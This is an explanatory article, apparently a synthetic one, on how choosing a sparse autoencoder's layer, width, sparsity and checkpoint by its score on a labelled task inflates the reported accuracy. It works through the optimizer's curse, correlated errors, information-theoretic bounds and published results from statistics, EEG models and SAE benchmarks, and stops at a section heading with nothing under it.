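# Choosing the layer, width and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder by its accuracy on the task that judges it

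## What has to be chosen before a sparse autoencoder can be tested on a task

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to look for the concepts a language model uses. For example, one direction may be active on the names of basketball teams and another on mentions of living rooms. Training an SAE requires a lot of text but no labels, so nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should find.

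It is harder to tell whether the directions are any good, since nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. One popular check is a task with known answers. If a handful of the SAE's directions are enough to separate spam from ordinary messages, that counts in the SAE's favour. But SAEs come in many versions, and someone has to pick one before the test. If they pick it by its accuracy on the task, the reported accuracy will tend to be too high. They will also have used labels, and the method was appealing because it didn't need any.

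### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector's value at a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers.

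An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into $M$ latents, with $M$ usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximate copy $\hat{x}$ of the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the basic version like this:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

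ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so each latent is either off or on to some degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. The copy $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant plus the directions whose latents are on, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make this loss small on average over millions of tokens:

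$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sum of the latent values (their L1 norm) multiplied by $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty. The two terms conflict because a better copy generally takes more active latents. Training balances them, so that a typical token activates tens or hundreds of latents out of many thousands.

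### The four choices

The layer has to be chosen first, because an ordinary SAE is trained on the activations of a single layer. The information a task needs may not be present yet in an early layer, while the last layers tend to be specialised for predicting the next token. For that reason, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer five-sixths of the way through the models of the GPT-4 family and three-quarters of the way through the much smaller GPT-2. Choosing a layer on this basis requires no labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because classifiers trained directly on the activations did best there, a comparison that requires labels.

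Width is the number of latents, $M$. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to a million. As width grows, a broad latent often splits into several more specific ones. A narrow SAE might therefore suit a task about sport in general, while a wide one might suit a task about basketball, so the right width may depend on how specific the task's labels are.

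L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. With the loss above, a researcher can reach a wanted L0 only by trying values of $\lambda$ and measuring the L0 that each gives. The L1 term also has the side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, which keeps the largest few latents, say 32, and sets the rest to zero. The researcher then sets L0 directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, each latent has a learned threshold below which it stays off, and a penalty term pulls L0 towards a chosen target.

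The remaining choice is the training checkpoint, a saved copy of the SAE from some point in its training. Most people use the last one, but earlier ones can also be tested. Karvonen and colleagues scored copies saved at six points between 0 and 500 million tokens of training, and Chanin (2026) saved 28 copies of each SAE in one experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Some of these choices have defaults. The download page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* SAEs recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60, although this "might vary depending on your exact use case".

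### Why the lowest loss does not pick the best SAE

The SAE with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best one, because losses can't be compared directly across layers. McDougall and colleagues note that the raw size of activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. If the activations at one layer are ten times as long as at another, an equally faithful copy has a squared error a hundred times as large.

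The usual way to correct for scale is to divide the error by the error of always predicting the average activation. The resulting fraction still means different things at different layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, a single direction holds 93–94% of the variation in the activations. At the last layer the corresponding share is 11%. SAEs reconstruct such a dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error is in the remaining variation. If the dominant direction has share $w$, the error on the rest is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error. A reported error of 1% therefore means that the SAE misses about 15% of the remaining variation at the two earlier layers, and at most 1.1% at the last.

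Within one layer, width and L0 cause a different trouble. A larger dictionary and more active latents both make copying easier, whatever the latents mean. The results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) for TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B follow this pattern:

| L0 | Error at width 4,096 | Error at width 16,384 | Error at width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.11 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| 40 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 1.82 |

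Choosing by reconstruction error would always lead to the widest and least sparse SAE available. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair for this reason, since an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and be of no interest. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes the same limit as one in which every data point gets its own latent. Adding the sparsity term back does not make the comparison fair, because SAEs trained with different values of $\lambda$ have minimised different functions.

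Losses are comparable only between checkpoints of a single training run. Even then, a low loss is useful only if better copying improves accuracy on the task, and the two are only weakly related. Delisle and Tan changed the training so that the SAE no longer had to copy the dominant direction. The error on the remaining variation fell in every model, by as much as 33.9% in one, but average accuracy over four classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in each. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) found that rescaling the activations before training raised accuracy with a single latent from 0.754 to 0.809 but made the copy slightly worse. On artificial data with known concepts, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that the SAE design with the best classification scores was poor at reconstruction. These experiments varied the training method or the design,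 so they do not show how much the two scores diverge when only width or L0 changes. They do show that neither score can be used in place of the other, which Karvonen and colleagues also concluded from a comparison of over 200 SAEs.

### One labelled task from start to finish

The last thing to choose is the task. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 tasks, each a set of short texts with yes-or-no labels. In one, the label is 1 if an English sentence contains the phrase "living room" and 0 if it does not.

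The first step is to run every sentence through Gemma-2-9B and keep the activation of the last token at layer 20. With 1,024 training sentences, this gives a table of 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns. The SAE's encoder then converts each row into latents. For an SAE of width 131,000, the new table has about that many columns, and almost all the values in each row are zero.

Most of those latents have nothing to do with living rooms, so the next step is to keep only $k$ of them. For each latent $i$ the researchers take its average value over the training sentences with label 1 (written $\bar{z}_i^{(1)}$), subtract its average over those with label 0 (written $\bar{z}_i^{(0)}$), and ignore the sign:

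$$\Delta_i = \left|\bar{z}_i^{(1)} - \bar{z}_i^{(0)}\right|$$

The $k$ latents with the largest $\Delta_i$ stay. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used 16 or 128. On these they fit a logistic regression, which gives each latent a weight, adds up the weighted values and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{label}=1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + c)}}$$

Here $z$ holds only the $k$ chosen latents, and $w$ and $c$ are fitted. The resulting classifier is a sparse probe. In the living-room task, a single latent separates the two classes almost perfectly. An automatic labelling system described that latent as responding to references to specific rooms, particularly living rooms. A baseline probe is a classifier fitted to the 3,584 numbers of the activation, without the SAE.

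Details differ between studies. Karvonen and colleagues average the latents over all tokens of a text instead of taking the last token, use $k$ of 1, 2 or 5, and test on 35 tasks with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples each. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same procedure and also applies it to the raw activation values for comparison.

The test also needs a score for the probe, commonly accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly at a fixed cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen example with label 1 a higher probability than a randomly chosen example with label 0. A perfect probe has an AUC of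 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUC and accuracy can differ on the same predictions. If a probe gives three positive examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative ones 0.6 and 0.1, the positive example has the higher probability in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five examples correctly, an accuracy of 0.6. AUC is also the safer score when one class is rare. If 95% of the labels are "no", a probe that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 95% but an AUC of 0.5.

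Labelled examples serve three separate purposes. The training set provides the class averages used to pick the $k$ latents, and then the data for fitting the regression's weights. The validation set is used to choose between finished candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values for the strength of the penalty on large regression weights and kept the one with the best validation AUC. With more than 128 labelled examples, they set aside a fifth for validation; with fewer, they generally used cross-validation, which rotates the examples through this role. The test set is used only for the final score. Theirs held 1,945 examples on average and never fewer than 100.

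### Sixty settings

The walk-through took the SAE as given, but in practice a researcher has to choose one. With 4 layers, 3 widths and 5 values of L0, there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 SAEs to consider, counting only the last checkpoint of each. With six checkpoints each, there are 360 settings. Numbers of this size are ordinary. For example, Gemma Scope 2 offers 48 combinations for the main activations of each Gemma 3 model (4 layers, 4 widths and 3 values of L0), plus a coarser selection at every layer.

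Once the SAEs are trained, testing them all takes little time. Karvonen and colleagues timed their probing test at about three minutes per SAE of width 16,000 on a consumer graphics card, after a shared set-up. At that speed, testing 60 SAEs takes about three hours and produces 60 sparse probes with different scores, which makes it tempting to report the best.

Published work already uses task performance to make such choices. *Less is Enough* (2026) justifies choosing layer 16 over layer 24 partly by better results on its downstream tasks, with a gap of 3.46% on detecting toxic text. *FaCT* (2025), a study of image models, tried a higher L0 at one layer because the lower values "led to low accuracy". Both choices are reasonable in themselves, since an SAE meant for a task should work on it. But how far the reported accuracy can be trusted depends on which data was used to make the choice.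 Kantamneni and colleagues warn that anyone who builds probes from many SAEs and keeps the one with the best test AUC could wrongly conclude that SAEs beat the baselines.

The usual division into training, validation and test sets determines which labels are used to fit, tune and grade the probe, but does not by itself determine how to choose the SAE. The experimenter must also decide whether to choose among the 60 SAEs using the task's test labels, its validation labels, labels from other tasks, or no labels at all.

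## Why the best score out of many is too high

If the researcher scores all 60 sparse probes on the test set and reports the highest accuracy, that number will be too high on average. No probe was fitted to the test labels, but the researcher used them to choose which of the 60 accuracies to report.

Selection inflation is how much the chosen setting's reported score exceeds its expected score on new data from the same source. It is an average over the test sets the researcher might have drawn, so in any one study the winning score may be about right or even too low, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. The same inflation arises if someone picks a setting on a validation set and then reports its validation score as the result.

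### The noise in a single score

A test set is a sample of the texts a probe might meet. If a probe classifies 80% of all such texts correctly, its true accuracy is 0.80, but on 300 particular texts it might get 233 right, or 247. For setting $j$, write

$$a_j = p_j + e_j$$

where $a_j$ is the measured accuracy, $p_j$ the true accuracy and $e_j$ the sampling noise, which averages zero over many test sets. The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) with $n$ test examples is

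$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true accuracy of 0.80 and 300 examples, $s$ is 2.3 percentage points, so scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are both unremarkable. With 1,945 examples, the average test set size across the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, $s$ is 0.9 points. The same study used 300 examples per task to test probes on altered texts, such as texts in another language.

When one setting is fixed in advance, this noise doesn't bias its score, which is too high about as often as it is too low.

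### Taking the highest of many

If all 60 settings have the same true accuracy of 0.80, their measured scores differ only because of noise. The highest-scoring setting is the one that happened to make the fewest mistakes on this sample, and its true accuracy is still 0.80.

How far the winning score lies above 0.80 depends on $E_m$, the average value of the largest of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

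| Number of settings, $m$ | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, $E_m$ | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.32 | 2.9 |

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the same 0.85 for three equal options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an overestimate of about twice the noise for 30 options.

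If the settings' errors are independent, the inflation is $s \times E_m$. For 60 settings and 300 test examples, this is 2.3 × 2.32, or about 5.4 points. The researcher would on average report an accuracy of 0.854 for an SAE whose probe has a true accuracy of 0.80. With 1,945 examples, the inflation is about 2.1 points.

The table also shows that the inflation grows slowly with the number of settings tried, since a new setting adds to it only by beating the best score so far. Testing six checkpoints of every SAE instead of one raises the number of settings from 60 to 360 but increases the inflation by only about a quarter, or less if successive checkpoints make nearly the same mistakes.

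### Errors that the settings share

Independent errors are an extreme case. All 60 probes are tested on the same sentences, and if one probe gets a sentence wrong, others probably will too. If the sample happens to contain many hard sentences, all 60 scores drop together, and a shift common to every score does not change which is highest.

To put this in a formula, suppose that every pair of settings has the same correlation $r$ between their noise terms. Each noise term then splits into a part that all settings share and a part of its own:

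$$e_j = s\left(\sqrt{r}\,c + \sqrt{1-r}\,z_j\right)$$

Here $c$ and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are independent standard normals. The variance of $e_j$ is $s^2(r + 1 - r) = s^2$, as it should be, and two different settings have only $c$ in common, which gives them a correlation of $r$. When the researcher takes the maximum over $j$, the shared part comes along unchanged, and its average is zero. Only the maximum of the $z_j$ remains:

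$$\text{selection inflation} = s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;E_m$$

For 60 settings with a true accuracy of 0.80, the formula gives these values, in percentage points:

| Test examples | Independent errors ($r = 0$) | Correlated errors ($r = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,945 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The value of 0.9 is an assumption, there to show how much depends on shared errors. What it amounts to is easier to see from the probes' predictions. On a yes-or-no task, if two probes disagree about a sentence, exactly one of them is right. Let $d$ be the share of sentences on which they disagree. If the two have equal true accuracy, the difference between their correctness on a random sentence has variance $d$, and it also equals $2p(1-p)(1-r)$, so

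$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

At an accuracy of 0.80, two probes whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 disagree on 3.2% of sentences. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 32%. Substituting for $r$ gives an inflation of $E_m\sqrt{d/2n}$, where $d$ is the fraction of sentences on which two probes disagree. A researcher can measure $d$ without any labels.

Using a single $r$ for every pair is also a simplification, because two SAEs at the same layer with neighbouring values of L0 will probably make more similar errors than two at different layers. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) covers the general case. For normally distributed scores with any pattern of correlations, the inflation is the expected maximum of normals with the same correlations, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the number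 of test examples therefore halves the inflation, whatever the correlations are. In the independent case, going from 300 sentences to 1,200 raises the number of lucky correct answers from about 16 to 32 but lowers their share of the test set from 5.4% to 2.7%.

### One setting for each task, or one for all of them

With 113 tasks, the researcher can either pick the best of the 60 settings separately for each task, or average each setting's scores over all the tasks and pick the setting with the best average.

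If the researcher picks separately and then reports the average of the 113 winning scores, that average is too high by as much as each winning score is in expectation, which is about 2.1 points with 1,945 test examples and independent errors. Averaging removes most of the random error but not this bias, so the inflated average will look very precise.

If the researcher averages each setting's scores over all the tasks before picking the best setting, the scores being compared are less noisy. A setting's mean score over 113 tasks has noise of $s/\sqrt{113}$, which is 0.085 points instead of 0.9, and the best of 60 such means is too high by only 0.2 points. This calculation assumes that the test sets are equally large and that errors on different tasks are unrelated. In a real collection the figure would be somewhat higher, because small test sets add more noise than large ones remove, and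 errors on tasks that reuse the same texts would cancel less well.

Kantamneni and colleagues did something close to the pooled version. To narrow down the many available SAEs, they calculated each one's average test AUC over all 113 of their tasks. They found that width mattered little and that a higher L0 helped, and they kept the SAEs with the largest L0 at three widths. This choice used test labels, but an average over 113 tasks has so little noise that the choice can have added little to their scores, even though the noise in AUC differs somewhat from the noise in accuracy.

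However, if different tasks really need different widths, pooling their scores to choose one width for all tasks misses those differences, which choosing a width for each task may find.

### When some settings really are better

So far the settings have been equally good, which makes the search pointless. If they differ, the highest score reflects both luck and merit, and the inflation is no larger than in the equal case with the same noise. This is because the winner's noise cannot exceed the largest noise among all the settings, which is the inflation when the settings are equal. De la Pena and colleagues also prove that the winning score exceeds the true accuracy of the best setting on the list by an expected amount between zero and the inflation of the equal case, and that the excess per test example shrinks to zero as the test set grows.

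Smith and Winkler simulated the shrinkage for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The gap between neighbours and the inflation are both in units of the noise:

| Gap between true values | Expected inflation | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures correct an error in the original simulation that made the inflation fall much faster, to 0.22 at a gap of 1. In the corrected results, nearly two-thirds of the inflation remains when the gap equals the noise, so modest real differences do not eliminate the problem.

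For 60 settings it is more natural to imagine true accuracies scattered around 0.80 in a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. Write $v = s\sqrt{1-r}$ for the part of the noise that differs between settings. The measured scores then scatter with standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2 + v^2}$, and the winner's expected lead over the average setting is $E_m\sqrt{\tau^2+v^2}$. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+v^2)$ of that lead is real, and the rest is inflation:

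$$\text{real gain} = \frac{E_m\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+v^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{E_m\,v^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+v^2}}$$

If true accuracies typically differ from their average by one point (another assumption), the results in percentage points are:

| Test examples | $r$ | Real gain from choosing | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,945 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
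| 1,945 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, a researcher would report a lead of nearly six points over the average SAE, but less than one point of that lead is real. In the last row, almost all of the lead is real. In every row, the winner can be expected to do better than a setting picked at random, so it is sensible to choose by score, but it is a mistake to report the same score as the winner's accuracy.

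One remedy is to correct the estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends starting from a prior distribution over the true values and updating it by Bayes' rule. In the bell-curve case, this multiplies the winner's lead by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+v^2)$, which is about 65% in the second row. But the researcher has to know $\tau$ and $v$, and a wrong guess at either gives a wrong correction.

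If there is already a good default, a noisy search can also lead to a worse choice than using the default. Suppose one recommended SAE has a true accuracy of 0.82 and the other 59 have 0.80. With 300 test examples and independent errors, the recommended SAE gets the highest score only about 9% of the time. The rest of the time, the researcher picks a worse SAE because it scored higher. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the recommended SAE gets the highest score about 65% of the time.

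### How many bits the choice takes from the labels

The formulas above assume bell curves and a researcher who always picks the highest score. A more general argument needs neither assumption and bounds how much the test scores can influence the choice. A choice of one setting from 60 can carry at most $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9, bits of information about the test labels, however the researcher makes it.

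Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this into a bound. Let $T$ be the chosen setting and $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ the full list of measured scores. The mutual information $I(T; a)$ measures how much knowing the scores reduces uncertainty about which setting the researcher will choose. It is zero if the choice ignores the scores, and at most $\ln m$ in natural units (one bit is 0.69 natural units). For scores that are averages over $n$ independent examples, Russo and Zou prove that

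$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[a_T - p_T]\,\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;a)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ limits how widely a single example's result can vary. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend the result to infinitely many candidates and also give the simple case needed here. An example is either right or wrong, so its result lies between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is ½. With $m$ candidates the bound becomes

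$$\text{selection inflation} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2n}}$$

For 60 settings and 300 test examples, the bound is $\sqrt{4.09/600} = 0.083$, or 8.3 points. The direct calculation gave 5.4 points for independent errors and 1.7 for a correlation of 0.9, so the bound holds but is loose. It uses a $\sigma$ of ½, which is correct for a probe that is right half the time, but at an accuracy of 0.80 the standard deviation is 0.4. It also in effect replaces the expected maximum of 2.32 with $\sqrt{2\ln 60}$, which is 2.86.

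The bound is loose, but it holds however the researcher chooses, even if they pick the second-highest score or the highest among SAEs whose latents they like. It is also tighter when one setting is very likely to win. If one setting would win on 95% of possible test sets and the other 59 split the remaining 5% equally, the choice has an entropy of only about 0.6 bits, and the bound falls from 8.3 points to 2.6. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 options, one of them better than the rest, and found that the uncertainty about the winner and the inflation both fell as the better option's advantage grew.

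If the scores play no part in choosing an SAE, the choice carries no information about them and does not inflate the chosen SAE's score. For their tests on altered texts, Kantamneni and colleagues used a single SAE, which they picked because written descriptions of its latents were available. Choosing it for that reason does not bias its score on those 300 examples.

Counting bits also explains why separate and pooled selection differ. Choosing one SAE for all 113 tasks uses at most 5.9 bits of information from all the labels combined, while choosing one for each task can use 5.9 bits from each task's labels, or 667 bits in total.

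The results so far concern the average error, but a researcher may want a guarantee for the test set actually in use. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a standard one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $m$ scores lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2m/\delta)/2n}$ of its true value, where $n$ is the number of test examples. For 60 settings and 95% confidence, the margin is 11.4 points with 300 examples and 4.5 with 1,945. The researcher must fix the list of settings before seeing any of the test labels. Choosing further settings after looking at some of the scores breaks this condition and requires a separate theory.

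### How statisticians first measured it

This problem predates SAEs. Researchers who classified tissue samples by gene activity ran into it early, because they had thousands of measurements per sample and few samples. They commonly tuned a classifier by cross-validation and then reported the lowest cross-validated error.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this practice on at least 1,000 artificial datasets. Each had 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 simulated gene measurements per sample. The measurements had the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. For each dataset, they tried a range of tuning values, kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and measured the resulting classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

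The first classifier, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average profile and has one value to tune. Its lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%, while its true error was 50.0%, 12.2 points higher. For the second, a support vector machine with two values to tune, the gap was 8.3 points. For each classifier, the lowest cross-validated error was more than 20 points below the true error on over a fifth of the datasets.

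The formula for selection inflation can be used to estimate how many independent settings would produce these numbers. With 40 samples and a true error of 50%, the noise $s$ is 7.9 points. An inflation of 12.2 points is 1.54 times that, which is what ten independent settings would produce, and 8.3 points corresponds to about four. These estimates are only approximate, because cross-validation reuses the same samples for training and testing. Still, the support vector machine's two values ranged over many powers of two, and most settings in that grid evidently led to much the same mistakes.

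Varma and Simon's datasets were tiny and contained no signal, so their figures are close to a worst case. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tested more ordinary conditions, using thirteen benchmark datasets, most of them real, and a kernel classifier with only two values to tune. They estimated the classifier's error in two ways. In one, they tuned it once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the tuned values. In the other, called nested cross-validation, they tuned it again inside each fold without using the held-out part.

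Tuning on all the data gave the lower error on all thirteen datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 points, with a median of 0.2, and exceeded twice its standard error on eleven datasets. These differences are much smaller than 12 points, but Cawley and Talbot point out that the differences between competing classifiers on these benchmarks are often no larger.

Cawley and Talbot also showed that the bias can make one method falsely appear better than others. Three types of classifier were statistically indistinguishable over the thirteen datasets when evaluated properly. Many earlier studies had used a shortcut on the same benchmarks. They tuned on the first five of a dataset's random splits, then applied the median of the tuned values to all the splits. When Cawley and Talbot used this shortcut for only one classifier, it scored significantly better than the other two. Its error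 on a heart-disease dataset fell from 16.7% to 15.7%. Part of that drop came from the median being steadier than a single tuning, since an advantage remained in an artificial experiment that reused no test data. The shortcut also helped some methods more than others, lowering the error on the same heart data by 1.0 points for one classifier and 0.3 for another.

Tuning more values can make the chosen classifier worse. Cawley and Talbot also compared the two-value classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate scale for every input feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so the best flexible classifier must be at least as good as the best simple one. On the heart data, the flexible version had a lower cross-validated error, the quantity it was tuned on, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. It did significantly better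 on only one of the thirteen datasets. On artificial data, the cross-validated error kept falling during tuning, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

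## How much each choice changes task accuracy, and how noisy the measurements are

A winning SAE's lead may reflect both a real difference in accuracy between settings and chance variation in their scores. Researchers have measured both, mostly as averages over many tasks. Layer choice can change accuracy by many points, while width and L0 usually change it by two or three. The choice of checkpoint matters little after early training. Several popular SAE tests are too noisy to detect a two- or three-point difference in a single run.

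### Layer

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measures in detail what happens when researchers pick a layer by its test score, though in EEG models rather than SAEs. Jeon, Cho and Suh tested six neural networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up from the scalp. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at each layer, then compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. They did this for a trained and an untrained copy of each network on three datasets, which gave 36 comparisons.

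The layer chosen on validation data scored 3.4 points lower on average than the layer chosen on the test set, and at most 19.1 points lower. In nine of the 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer chosen on the test set scored higher than the network's last layer, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than a point below the last layer. For one network, a lead of 0.6 points over the last layer became a deficit of 13.9 when the layer was chosen on validation data.

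The size of the drop varies greatly between the three datasets:

| Dataset | Test examples | Average drop (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy (AUC) | 159 | 7.5 | 19.1 |
| Four imagined movements (accuracy) | 1,152 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Two imagined movements (AUC) | 2,600 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

These drops are not pure selection inflation. Let $T$ be the layer with the highest test score and $V$ the layer chosen on validation data, with $a$ for measured and $p$ for true scores. Then

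$$a_T - a_V = (a_T - p_T) + (p_T - p_V) - (a_V - p_V)$$

On average, the first bracket equals the selection inflation. The last bracket averages zero because the test set was not used to choose $V$. The middle bracket is the true difference between the two chosen layers, which also averages zero if the validation and test sets are similar and equally large. The first two datasets have validation and test sets of almost equal size, so most of the 7.5 and 1.6 points is probably inflation. The third has only 520 validation examples, so poorer layer choices may account for part of its 1.1 points.

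A drop of 7.5 points is more than chance alone should produce with 159 independent examples. One of the networks had twelve places to fit a probe, and for twelve settings with independent errors and an accuracy of 0.80, the formula for selection inflation gives about five points. The drop was probably larger because all 159 test examples came from four people. A probe's errors on the same person's recordings are probably correlated, so the test set contains less information than 159 independent examples would. A text dataset built from a few templates or documents would have the same problem.

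When layers really differ in accuracy, it matters less whether the layer is chosen on validation or test data. On the two-movement dataset, one network had an AUC of 0.708 at an early layer and 0.507 at its last. The same layer was best on both validation and test data, so choosing on validation data did not lower the test AUC.

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs at three layers in each of two models, using Gemma Scope, an earlier Google release of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Sparse-probing scores rose from layer 5 to 12 to 19 in Gemma-2-2B, and from layer 9 to 20 to 31 in Gemma-2-9B. The rise in both models suggests that the effect is real. The best of the three layers is about three-quarters of the way through each model, close to the depth that Gao and colleagues chose without labels. But that layer did worst in each model on another test, which measures whether switching off latents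 can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, with scores near zero at every width.

### Width and L0

Karvonen and colleagues also trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They used one middle layer in each of two models and trained every SAE on the same text in the same order. Sparse-probing scores fell within a narrow range and were little help in choosing a width or L0.

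The best L0 depended on the purpose. A low L0 often made latents easier to describe in words, a high one gave more accurate reconstructions of the activations, and a moderate one sometimes did best on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. There were exceptions, such as the highest scores with a single latent, which came from basic ReLU SAEs of width 65,000 with an L0 above 200. Karvonen and colleagues compared different kinds of test rather than different labelled datasets, so their result doesn't show whether detecting spam needs a different L0 from detecting sport.

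Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give exact figures for 24 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEBench's default probing test with one latent. The table shows 16 of these SAEs, each from a single training run on 500 million tokens. The L0 is about 80 in the third column and 160 in the fourth, except for the wider ReLU SAEs, where it is 107 and 220.

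| Type of SAE | Width | Accuracy, lower L0 | Accuracy, higher L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 16,000 | 0.765 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 65,000 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| JumpReLU | 16,000 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| JumpReLU | 65,000 | 0.718 | 0.709 |
| Matryoshka | 16,000 | 0.806 | 0.785 |
| Matryoshka | 65,000 | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| ReLU | 16,000 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| ReLU | 65,000 | 0.776 | 0.808 |

Within a type of SAE, doubling L0 (the average number of active latents per token) changes accuracy by 0.6 to 6.1 points, with a median of 2.0, and quadrupling the width changes it by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The type of SAE makes a larger difference. Accuracy averages about 0.73 for BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. It averages about 0.79 for the other two types, including Matryoshka, which trains the first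 part of the dictionary to work on its own.

The lower L0 does better in seven of the eight rows, but the order often reversed when Ghosh and colleagues trained the same SAEs on less data. For JumpReLU at width 16,000, the higher L0 scored better at all three smaller amounts. For BatchTopK with an L0 of 80, the narrower SAE leads by 3.4 points in the table, but the wider one led by 6.1 after 5 million tokens. Either the best width and L0 change with the amount of training, or a good part of these differences is due to chance. L0 hardly mattered for the ReLU SAEs of width 16,000, where the six values tried, from 84 to 1,290, gave accuracies between 0.796 and 0.808.

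The apparent effect of width also depends on which tasks are averaged. Chanin tested two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer five times each. With one latent, the default test gave an average accuracy of 0.756 at width 16,000 and 0.722 at width 65,000. On the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, both SAEs scored 0.763.

### Checkpoints and the amount of training data

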